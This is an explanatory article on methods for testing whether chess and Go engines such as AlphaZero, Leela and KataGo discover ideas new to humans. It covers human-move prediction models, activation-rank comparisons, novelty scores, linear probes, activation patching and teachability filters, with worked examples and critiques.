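A machine's best move may be one that people have known for centuries. Move 37 put an old shape in an unusual place. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about learning algorithms, cites it among its evidence that AI can "invent new knowledge". Whether the move counts as new depends on which meaning of "new" is used. There are at least four, and each needs its own test.

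| Meaning of "new" | How to test it | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has played the move in a recorded game | Search a database of games | After the opening, most positions have never occurred before |
| Human players would rarely choose the move | Use a model trained to predict human moves | Rare moves include blunders, and moves that experts find only after long thought |
| Books and teachers do not contain the idea | Search the literature and ask teachers | Players may know things that nobody has written down |
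| Experts cannot state the idea | Ask them to explain it, then see whether they recognise it in unfamiliar positions | Experts may use an idea well without being able to explain it |

### Game records and books

Searching for an exact position works well in the opening, where many games follow the same moves. Later in the game, the researcher has to decide how similar a past example must be to count as a precedent. A search for any shoulder hit on the fifth line will find more precedents than a search for one with the same stones around it.

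In one position that Schut and colleagues discuss, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, provokes a pawn to advance to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The researchers acknowledge that human players often provoke weaknesses like this. They think a queen sacrifice a few moves later, which works only because the pawn has moved to h6, may be new. A search of game records would probably find many games with the bishop manoeuvre but none with the whole sequence. The sacrifice also occurs only in a variation that AlphaZero calculated. If a grandmaster had seen the same idea and the opponent had avoided it, no game record would show it.

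Novelty is easier to establish when people have studied a single position for a long time. Problem 120 in a collection by the Go master Inoue Dosetsu Inseki dates from the 1700s and is reputed to be the hardest Go problem in the world. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a network trained specially on this problem found a few key new moves in 2019. Thomas Redecker and other researchers then spent years refining the solution using later networks. This is good evidence of novelty because anyone can compare the moves with earlier published solutions. But a new solution to one problem isn't necessarily an idea that players can use elsewhere.

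### Predicting which moves people would choose

For positions that no database contains, researchers can use a model trained on human games to estimate how likely people are to play each move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the first version of Maia, the best-known chess model of this kind. It is a set of networks for players rated from 1100 to 1900. The networks resemble AlphaZero's, but they are trained to predict the move a person played, whether or not it was good. They predict without a tree search, because searching made the predictions worse. Each network was most accurate for players near the rating it had trained on. The least accurate pairing, the 1900 network predicting the moves of 1100-rated players, matched 46% of moves, which equalled the best result of the ordinary chess programs Stockfish and Leela at any human level.

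*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single one, trained on 169 million games. Its successor, Maia-3, comes from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*. It makes a prediction in three steps:

1. It takes in the current position, the seven positions before it, and both players' ratings.
2. For every pair of squares, it computes a score for moving a piece from one to the other.
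3. It converts the scores of the legal moves into probabilities.

Monroe and colleagues tested Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from online blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. The move it rated most probable matched the player's move in 57.1% of positions, compared with 51.6% for the first Maia and 52.0% for Maia-2. A larger model called Allie, from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), reached 55.9%. Dziwniel and Lu, in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (November 2026), added the time left on the players' clocks as an input. Their model matched 57.88% of moves, compared with 57.46% for Maia-3. The gap widened when they included faster games and players short of time, with their model matching 56.79% and Maia-3 55.45%.

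These percentages are a poor measure of how well a model can identify unusual moves. Suppose a model gives one move a 40% chance and another 35%, and the person plays the second. The prediction counts as wrong, although the move was not surprising. *UniMaia* (2026) therefore also reports the probability that a model gives to the move played. A novelty test depends on very small probabilities, which researchers can check across many moves. If they collect a million moves that the model rated at 1 in 10,000, people should have played about 100 of them. A result close to that would show that the estimates are right on average, but not that the estimate for any particular move is right.

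Blunders can have a low probability too, so the test must also require that a deep search by a strong program rates the move highly. Even then, the move may be surprising only to the kind of player the model represents. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that Maia-2 puts everyone rated 2000 or higher into one category, so it can't distinguish a strong club player from a world champion. Dziwniel and Lu's tests cover ratings from 1200 to 2500 on an online site. Models of individual grandmasters would be more relevant. *Matilda* (2026) reports that adapting Maia to one player used to require at least 5,000 of that player's games, but a newer method needs about 20.

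Time to think also matters. KataGo has a network that predicts human Go moves. The release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, compare its predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" and say it will be less accurate for strong players, who calculate before they move. Lee Sedol's move 78 illustrates the difference, because a human found it even though it was improbable.

Maia-3 learned from games played between January 2023 and July 2025, long after chess players had begun studying with engines, so it may rate a move as typical of human play even if people first learned it from a machine. The KataGo network partly solves this problem, because users can set it to imitate professionals from a particular year. A move that was improbable for a professional in 2015 but common a few years later would be a good candidate for something people learned from machines.

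### What AlphaZero learned late

Schut and colleagues looked for new ideas in what AlphaZero learned late in its training. They had it play 1,308 games from various openings and kept the 3,974 positions in which the final network and an earlier one, 75 Elo points weaker, chose different moves. In the 2023 version of their paper, they state that a 75-point lead gives an expected score of 68%, but the standard formula gives 61%. A score of 68% would require a lead of about 131 points, so the two networks were closer in strength than the 68% figure suggests.

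Some evidence suggests that networks learn human ideas first. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that many human concepts became readable from the network's activations at around the same stage of training, when its knowledge of openings was also developing rapidly. Facebook AI (2019) reported that its Go program ELF OpenGo stopped getting better at predicting professionals' moves before it had completed 10% of its training. The program kept getting stronger after that, so most of its later progress did not make its moves more like a professional's.

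Still, a network can be slow to learn something that people learn early, as KataGo was with ring-shaped groups. The two versions of AlphaZero may also choose different moves only because the moves are about equally good. Schut and colleagues say that the filter selects complex positions but does not ensure that the ideas in them are new to humans.

### Comparing human and AlphaZero games inside the network

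To test for novelty more directly, Schut and colleagues compared what happens inside AlphaZero's network when it processes positions from the two kinds of games:

1. They took 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and 17,184 from AlphaZero's.
2. They fed each position into AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations in a given layer. In layer 19, the last before the network splits into its policy and value parts, there are 16,384 of them.
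3. For each set of games, they arranged the activations in a table with one row per position.
4. They computed the rank of each table.

The rank is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by multiplying rows by numbers and adding the results. The rows (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) have rank 1 because all are multiples of the first. Adding the row (1, 0) raises the rank to 2. Schut and colleagues informally treat the rank as a stand-in for the number of concepts in the games.

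| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters' games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Highest possible rank | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have a rank about 5% higher at layer 19 and 3% higher at layer 23, which is in the policy part. Layers 20 and 21, in the value part, show almost no difference. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for new concepts in layers 19 and 23.

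At layer 19, AlphaZero's positions span 412 more independent directions than the human ones, so at least 412 independent directions can't be produced by combining these human positions. This doesn't mean AlphaZero has 412 extra concepts, because a network might use several directions for one concept, for example if it represents the same weakness differently on each side of the board, or pack several concepts into a few directions. The rank also gives equal weight to directions that vary a lot and those that barely vary. Because computers round numbers, it can depend on the threshold below which the calculation treats variation as zero.

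The sample size could also affect the rank. Schut and colleagues chose 17,184 positions because that is more than the number of activations in any layer, so the sample size doesn't limit the highest possible rank. But more positions could still raise the measured rank. Comparing several separate samples of grandmasters' games would help check this. If their ranks differed by hundreds, a gap of 412 would mean little.

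Using AlphaZero's own network for both sets may also bias the comparison. The network was trained on AlphaZero's games, so it may distinguish more finely between positions typical of those games than between positions typical of human ones. Repeating the comparison with a network trained on human games, such as Maia-3, would help show whether this is the case. Outsiders cannot repeat the original test, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, but they could run a similar one on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method.

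The higher rank for AlphaZero's games might reflect more varied positions rather than new concepts, because AlphaZero plays longer games than people do. Schut and colleagues reply that greater variety should also raise the rank of the input, but that rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games (728) than for human games (730).

This reply is weaker than it looks, because equal input ranks do not guarantee equal variety. Suppose the input consists of two features, each either 0 or 1, and the network adds a third number that is 1 only when both features are present. One set of games contains the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the network turns into (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the inputs and the activations both have rank 2. A second set also contains (1, 1). Its input rank is still 2, since (1, 1) is the sum of the other two inputs, but the network turns (1, 1) into (1, 1, 1), which raises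 the rank of the activations to 3. Longer games could produce extra combinations of familiar features in the same way, and so could games between beginners, which contain many positions that grandmasters would never reach.

### The novelty score

The ranks describe whole collections of games. To judge a single concept, Schut and colleagues derive a concept vector, a direction in activation space, from AlphaZero's search and calculate a novelty score for it. They measure how well they can rebuild this vector from the main directions in human games, and how well they can rebuild it from the main directions in AlphaZero's games.

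A standard technique called singular value decomposition supplies the directions. It lists them in order of how much of the activations they account for, each at right angles to the others. (The published formula takes them from the wrong half of the decomposition, where each vector has one entry per position instead of one per activation. This is probably a slip in the notation.) Write v for the concept vector, h₁ to hₖ for the first k directions in human games, and a₁ to aₖ for the first k in AlphaZero's. Then

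novelty score = min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖².

The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared entries, and "min" means choosing the β or γ that makes the error as small as possible. The score is positive if the concept can be rebuilt more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the human ones.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the concept vector is v = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the activations from human games vary mostly along the first axis, so h₁ = (1, 0), and those from AlphaZero's games mostly along the second, so a₁ = (0, 1). With k = 1, the best approximation of v using h₁ is (0.6, 0), with an error of 0.8² = 0.64. The best approximation using a₁ is (0, 0.8), with an error of 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

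If human games also vary a little along the second axis, their second direction is (0, 1), and with k = 2 their directions can rebuild v perfectly. The concept was therefore present in the human games all along. Its score was positive at k = 1 because one of its components was less prominent in those games.

Schut and colleagues partly guard against this by trying various values of k and keeping a concept only if AlphaZero's error is smaller at every value. If the largest k covers every direction in the human games, any concept fully contained in those games has a human error of zero. AlphaZero's error can't be smaller than that, so the concept is rejected. If the largest k doesn't cover every direction, a concept found in the human games can still pass because it is more prominent in AlphaZero's games.

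Filtering by the score removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed an earlier filter for whether another network could learn them. This figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so they might fit its directions better even when the idea is old. One could derive vectors for familiar concepts, such as king safety, from the same games and score them too. If most of those also passed, the score would depend more on where a vector came from than on whether the idea is new.

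### Absent from games or unknown to people

Even a perfect comparison of games would miss much of what people know. Strong players see many plans that are never played, because the opponent prevents them or another plan looks safer. The four grandmasters who later studied AlphaZero's positions gave mixed evidence about whether its ideas were new. They called one idea "something new" and another "not natural", but one grandmaster described a third idea as technically strong and still within the human perspective. Before any teaching, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles.

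Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, because a complex concept is usually related to known ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage. They argue that the concept may still be new in how it applies to particular arrangements of pieces. But almost any idea counts as new if one describes the position in enough detail. The claim is testable only if somebody can identify other positions where the concept applies and check whether experts fail to recognise it there.

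*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to measure learning that can also test whether a concept is new to humans. A person sees unfamiliar positions and predicts whether the machine's concept is present in each. If grandmasters could do this accurately before any teaching, they would already know the concept, even if none of them could put it into words.

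When an idea can be put into words, researchers can also look for it in books and show it to teachers, who may already know it. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scores an explanation of a move by how well the motif it describes carries over to new positions. Explanations from leading language models scored poorly, often because they relied on superficial features of the board. A method that looks for properties present after one move but not after another nearly tripled the average score. Explanations that score well give researchers something definite to check with books and teachers.

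## Checking what the network stores and what its search works out

A student may learn nothing general from a correct, new move if the only reason for it is a list of variations that the search worked out for that position. If the network favours the move before any search, it probably learned something from other positions that a student might also use elsewhere.

However, a stored preference isn't always worth learning, because it can be an accident of training. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main third moves that many players now consider equally good. Two of the networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave almost as much to the pawn move.

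### How strong the networks are without search

The simplest way to see what a network has stored is to switch off the tree search. The network can then play the move it gives the highest probability, or it can evaluate the position after each legal move and play the move that leads to the best one. The second method requires about 20 evaluations instead of one. Monroe and colleagues tested both methods with a new network for Leela Chess Zero, using a tournament among programs and 10,000 chess puzzles.

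| Network | Rating, most probable move | Rating, best value after one move | Puzzles solved by each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Leela network | 2374 | 2466 | 93.5% and 97.2% |
| Older Leela network of similar size | 2096 | 2168 | 82.1% and 92.5% |
| DeepMind's network with 270 million parameters | not tested | 2299 | 94.2% (second method) |

The ratings have a margin of error of about 40 points, but they are harder to compare with human ratings. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that the DeepMind network, rated 2299 among programs, reached 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess. Players' online ratings also run well above their tournament ratings. Nobody had tested any of these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments, so Miłosz and colleagues call them masters rather than grandmasters.

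No one has therefore proven that a chess network without search is superhuman. With search, versions of Leela that use the new network design have won tournaments that included Stockfish. So in chess, a surprising move by the full program is weak evidence that the network contains a new idea. Still, as TD-Gammon showed in backgammon, a network can correctly evaluate positions that stronger players misjudge.

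Puzzle scores are a poor substitute for ratings. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of a Leela network further on puzzles alone, the copy made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 rating points. By the Elo formula, it should score about 18% of the points in games against the original.

### Reading human concepts out of AlphaZero

A rating doesn't show which ideas a network contains. Researchers can look for a particular idea with a probe, a simple model that tries to read the idea off the network's activations:

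1. They write a program that computes the concept for any position. "Does the player to move have both bishops?" gives 1 or 0, while a concept such as mobility gives a range of values.
2. They run many positions through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. They find the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b for which the sum w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b comes closest to the concept's value, where z₁ to zₙ are the activations. The network itself stays unchanged.
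4. They test the sum on positions that they did not use to find the weights.
5. They repeat the procedure for other layers, and for copies of the network saved during training.

McGrath and colleagues took their positions from 100,000 human games. For concepts with a range of values, they used 100,000 positions to fit each probe and another 30,000 to test it. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older version of the program whose formula for judging positions has separate parts for king safety, threats and so on. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves. Because each layer has thousands of activations, they also penalised large weights in the probes, which pushes most weights to zero and makes it harder for a probe to fit coincidences.

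They scored these probes with a standard measure:

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

Suppose a concept has the values 0, 2 and 4 in three positions and the probe predicts 1, 2 and 3. The squared errors add up to 2. The concept's average value is 2, and the squared distances of its values from that average add up to 8, so r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0.

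The score for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position exceeded 0.75 after 10 of the network's 20 layers, from step 64,000 of the million-step training run onwards. Many other concepts were hard to read until about step 32,000. After that, accuracy usually rose from layer to layer until about the tenth and then levelled off. An opponent's threat of checkmate in one move became easier to read all the way through the network. A few concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, were hard to read in any layer.

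Kramnik, a former world champion and a member of the team, compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the probe results. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the version from step 16,000. He attributed this to the earlier version's crude understanding of what the pieces are worth. A separate calculation supports his explanation. McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result from the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. During training, the weights for these pieces moved toward the values that beginners learn from chess books, and were close to them after about 128,000 steps.

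AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so the probing results are good evidence that its network came to store ideas that people also have. Probing cannot reveal new ideas, because a probe can only test for a concept that somebody has already defined.

### Words from Go commentaries

Many Go concepts are too vague to program. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used the words of human reviewers instead. They collected 10,000 annotated games from the Go Teaching Ladder, a service where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players. They then trained probes to predict which of 30 common Go terms appeared in the reviewer's comment on a position.

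They probed two policy networks. One had learned to imitate human moves and played at the level of a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned through self-play. The score for each word is the chance that the probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

"Pincer", an attack on a stone that has approached a corner, scored 0.91 with both networks. "Ko", a repeating sequence of captures, scored 0.80 with the imitation network and 0.86 with ELF OpenGo. "Atari", a threat to capture on the next move, scored 0.69 and 0.73. These scores are low partly because reviewers often don't mention an atari that both players can see. The averages over all 30 terms were 0.68 and 0.70. For patterns such as walls and cuts, which the researchers detected by applying simple rules to the board rather than from comments,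 the averages were 0.96 and 0.98.

The rule-based patterns were easiest to predict from the early layers, and the words from the later ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the networks contain high-level abstractions similar to those that reviewers write about. But some words may be predictable for simpler reasons. For example, the probe scored about 0.85 on "fuseki", which means the opening, but a probe could do well on that word just by estimating how many stones are on the board.

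The two networks' scores for each word were also nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.97. ELF OpenGo is far stronger than the imitation network, so whatever makes it stronger hardly shows up in these scores.

### Controls, and what they cannot rule out

An accurate probe is only evidence about the network's training if the same probe does badly where it ought to. Researchers use several controls:

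| Control | What it guards against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probing the board as the network receives it | The concept is obvious before the network does anything | Probes could read most of AlphaZero's concepts poorly from the input, but simple piece counts easily |
| Probing an untrained network of the same design | The design or the probe does the work | Go terms were significantly harder to predict from an untrained network |
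| Testing on new positions | The probe has memorised its examples | AlphaZero's scores all come from positions kept aside for testing |
| Replacing the concept with random numbers | The probe has enough weights to fit anything | The score was zero in every layer |
| Predicting ordinary words | Comments are predictable for reasons unrelated to Go | Most of 60 ordinary words were hard to predict, but "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89 |

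The untrained network matters because it already computes thousands of numbers from the board. Some of these will correlate with a concept by chance, even though the network has learned nothing.

A concept can pass all these controls and still play no part in the choice of a move. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess model's reasoning, makes the general point that a computation may contain information it never uses. Stockfish's imbalance term, which scores particular combinations of pieces, may be an example in AlphaZero. Probes could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it added almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's estimate of the result.

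The choice of probe also affects the result. If the activations still determine where all the pieces stand, a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the board and calculate the concept on its own, so it would succeed even if the network had never computed the concept. Researchers therefore prefer linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations. But a linear probe can miss a concept that the network stores in a nonlinear form.

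Researchers tested whether a network that learned the board game Othello purely from lists of moves kept track of the black and white discs. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), linear probes made many errors, while small neural networks used as probes reduced the error to 1.7%. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports that similar probes failed on an untrained network, so the more powerful probes were not working out the board by themselves. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) reports that the researcher Neel Nanda later got linear probes to work by testing for whether a disc belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white.

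A linear probe for a disc's colour can fail even when the network stores all the information needed to work the colour out. Suppose the network stores m, which is 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and t, which is 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only use a sum of the form am + bt + c. The sum's values in the two cases where the disc is black add up to 2c, and so do its values in the two cases where the disc is white. The sum therefore can't be positive for every black disc and negative for every white one.

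### Do the deeper layers hold non-human ideas?

This problem affects the claim that deeper layers of a chess network drift towards "alien representations". Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues make this claim in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They probed DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network for six concepts, including knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where pawns protect a knight) and control of the centre, using examples from a collection of 1,500 positions labelled by experts. In the early layers, the best probes were right in up to 85% of cases. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had usually fallen to between 50% and 65%, and guessing would give about 50%.

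They also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess where the back-row pieces start in random order, so memorised openings don't help. Experts rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes fitted to ordinary chess did worse on these positions. The best result for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4%, and for control of the centre from 77.2% to 72.9%. The abstract describes the drop as 10–20%, but in the full results it ranges from about 1 to 12 percentage points. Chance alone could shift each figure by five or six points, even if each is based on all 240 positions.

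Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. That may be partly true, since the network plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. But the drop may also come from the probe. In ordinary chess, knight outposts tend to occur with certain pawn structures, and a probe could learn to detect the pawn structures instead. Probes fitted only to Chess960 did even worse for several concepts, but they had very few examples to learn from.

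Probe accuracy can fall in deeper layers even if the network isn't using ideas alien to humans. The network may use a concept in its early layers and then discard it, because its last layers only have to evaluate a move. The concept may also take a form that a linear probe can't read, like the colours in Othello. McGrath and colleagues suggest both explanations for AlphaZero, where probes could read Stockfish's measure of threats in the trained network's early layers but did so less accurately in later ones.

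A more flexible probe could help decide between these explanations. Lomasov and colleagues tried a small neural network that read a whole layer instead of the activations for a single item. It could in principle do almost everything the linear probes did, yet it scored 12 to 21 points lower on ordinary chess. It probably had too few examples, so its failure in the deeper layers is weak evidence about what they contain. The paper gives no results for an untrained network, so it is hard to judge how much of the 85% is due to training.

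Other networks do not show the same steady decline. Most human concepts stayed readable in AlphaZero after the tenth layer, and the Go terms were easiest to read in the later layers. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the computation of a Leela network into thousands of simpler components and checked some of them against hand-written rules. One component in a late layer marks the destination square of the network's preferred move, and 99.2% of its activity fitted that description. At least some of the computation in the late layers is therefore easy to understand once somebody looks for the right thing.

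### Changing the activations and watching the move

Researchers can check whether a network uses a piece of information by changing the activations that seem to carry it and seeing whether the move changes. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela's network, without tree search, to test whether it works out later moves before choosing the first one.

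In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect the choice of the knight move. The test, called activation patching, works like this:

1. The researchers take a puzzle that the network solves.
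2. They make a second version with a small change, such as an extra piece, that spoils the solution. They pick a change that strongly affects Leela's network but hardly affects a weaker one, because such a change is more likely to matter only to a player who looks ahead.
3. They run the network on the changed position and record its activations.
4. They run it on the original position again, but in one layer they replace the activations for one square with those from the changed position.
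5. They measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

The researchers express the fall in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability. In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers compared this with the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the one they had changed. The average fall for those squares was 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

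They also found a route the information takes. Transformers pass information between squares through components called attention heads, and one head in layer 12 often links the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting this link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, even though it is one of about 1.5 million in the network. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

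Together, these tests are strong evidence that the network computes later moves and uses them. But they cover only the roughly 22,500 puzzles, out of 900,000, that Jenner and colleagues kept because Leela's network solved them and a weaker one did not. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

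Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found large differences between the groups. The head in layer 12 was the most important when the opponent captured on the square of the first move and the third move went elsewhere. In some other groups, no single head had much effect. Cruz also found signs that the network computes the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to read. In a set of 609 puzzles, the network computed more than one line of play, and disturbing the squares of one line often made it switch to the other.

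Replacing activations can also disrupt a network by putting it into a state that never occurs in normal play. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) controls for this in tests on a language model that picks moves on a game board. The researchers used 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. Inserting late-layer activations from the paired board made the model choose that board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. Activations from an unrelated board changed the move in only 12 cases. The effect therefore came from the content of the paired board.

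Switching off the tree search does not remove all calculation, because the network itself has learned to look a few moves ahead. This makes it harder to separate stored ideas from calculation. A surprising move that the network favours without search may still depend on a short sequence of moves that works only in that position. Every strong human player already looks a few moves ahead, so this ability is not new to people.

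### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

The opposite mistake is also possible, since a move that appears only after a search may have been in the network all along. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) took the activations after each layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and fed them directly to the part that chooses the move, skipping the remaining layers. This gave them a separate player for each layer. The rating rose from 351 with no layers to 1117 after the twelfth of the 15 layers, and then to 2268 for the full network.

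In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the correct solution but the full network chose another move. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The solution usually involves a sacrifice, and in about two thirds of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Activation patching and probes confirmed that the network's look-ahead still worked in these positions. In 97% of them, the network estimated a better result after the correct move than after the one it chose.

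Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers prefer safe moves too strongly. They calculated a direction in the activations that makes the network put more weight on reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Pushing in random directions had much less effect. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

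With enough tree search, Leela also finds the lost solutions, which its network had already computed. But the network does not hold every solution that a search can find. Miłosz and colleagues found that a newer Leela network ranked the correct move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Further self-play training corrected some of these failures, but none where the network had given the solution a probability below about 5%.

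The network's first choice can be wrong even in very simple positions. Lin and colleagues describe one in which White can give checkmate immediately with the queen. The Leela network they studied gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. By suppressing components one at a time, they traced the error to some that give too much weight to a defensive problem around White's pawn on g2. Any search that tries the queen move will immediately detect the checkmate.

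## Finding concepts that no human has named

Probes only test for concepts that people have already defined, so looking for new ones requires another source of examples. Schut and colleagues take their examples from AlphaZero's search.

When the search scores one line of play clearly above another, there should be a reason, which may be an idea that no human has named. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" that is useful for some task and contains no irrelevant information. They also assume that the network represents each concept as a single direction, called its concept vector.

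### From a preferred line to a concept vector

Schut and colleagues start from positions in which AlphaZero's final network and a slightly weaker version choose different moves. They then proceed as follows:

1. They run the search and take the line of play that AlphaZero prefers, to a depth of five or ten single moves.
2. They take weaker lines from the same search, some branching off at the first move and others later. A line qualifies if AlphaZero's value estimate for it is at least 0.20 lower or the search visited it clearly less often. If two lines are about equally good, the choice between them may be arbitrary, so they ignore such pairs.
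3. They feed the positions in these lines into the network and record the activations in one layer.
4. They look for a vector that gives the preferred line a higher score than the weaker lines at every step.

The score of a position is v · z: multiply each activation in z by the matching entry of the vector v, and add up the results. Write z⁺(t) for the activations at step t of the preferred line and z⁻(t, j) for those at step t of weaker line j. The problem is then to

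minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t and j.

Schut and colleagues try to keep out irrelevant information by minimising the sum of the entries' absolute values, which pushes most entries to zero. When a line is good because it avoids something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

As printed, the constraints allow a vector of all zeros, because 0 ≥ 0. A useful calculation therefore also needs a minimum difference between the scores. The following example uses a minimum of 1, in a layer with only three activations.

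| | Preferred line | Weaker line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (3, 4, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| Step 2 | (4, 1, 2) | (3, 2, 1) | (1, −1, 1) |

If only step 1 mattered, the best vector would be (0, 0.5, 0), which scores the preferred line 2 and the weaker line 1. At step 2, however, this vector wrongly scores the weaker line higher, at 1 against 0.5. The best vector for both steps is (1, 0, 0), which scores the preferred line higher each time, at 3 against 2 in step 1 and 4 against 3 in step 2.

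No vector with a smaller sum of absolute values satisfies both constraints. Adding the constraints gives 2v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 2. The left side is at most twice the sum of the absolute values, so that sum must be at least 1.

In AlphaZero's layer 19, the vector has 16,384 entries and has to satisfy at most a few dozen constraints. A suitable vector therefore almost always exists, even if the activations are random numbers. Finding one is not evidence that AlphaZero represents a concept. To count as evidence, the vector also has to work in positions that weren't used to find it.

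### Prototypes and the teachability filter

To find prototypes of the concept, Schut and colleagues sampled 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games and ran the search on each. A position is a prototype if the vector again scores the preferred line higher than a weaker one at every step.

Some positions will pass this test by luck. If each comparison were a coin toss, a meaningless vector would pass all five steps in 1 position out of 32, or about 940 out of 30,000. The true number would probably be higher, because successive positions in a line resemble each other. So the prototypes may have nothing in common, even if there are many of them.

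Schut and colleagues deal with this by checking whether another network can learn something from the prototypes:

1. They divide the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set.
2. They choose a student from the copies of AlphaZero saved during its training. It is the latest copy whose first-choice move agrees with that of the final network, the teacher, in less than 20% of the test positions.
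3. They train the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on the training set.
4. They count how often the student now agrees with the teacher's first choice on the test set.
5. They compare this with a student that they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

The training reduces the distance between the teacher's move probabilities and the student's, using a standard measure. If the teacher gives a move the probability p and the student gives it q, the distance is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all moves. It is zero when they agree exactly, and about 0.19 when the teacher splits its probability 80% to 20% between two moves and the student splits it evenly.

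The comparison in step 5 is necessary because almost any lesson from a much stronger player should help a weak player. For the concepts that Schut and colleagues present in detail, the student was a network from step 16,000 of AlphaZero's training. Students taught with prototypes learned the test positions faster than students taught with random ones. After 50 passes through the prototypes, the prototype-taught students agreed with the teacher as often as a network with another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training.

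The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would remain, and the novelty score would reduce these to 17 or 18. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6% to the 20% rule, so many of the rejected concepts may have failed because no suitable student disagreed with the teacher often enough, rather than because a student tried and failed to learn them.

The filter also leaves some doubt about what the students learned. Students taught with prototypes improved more than the others even on random positions, so the prototypes may just have been better training material. In a further test, Schut and colleagues worked out which concepts tend to occur together, taught students one concept, and tested them on others. The students did significantly better on related concepts than on unrelated ones, after the researchers adjusted for how hard each concept was to learn. So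 at least part of what the students learned was specific to the concept they were taught.

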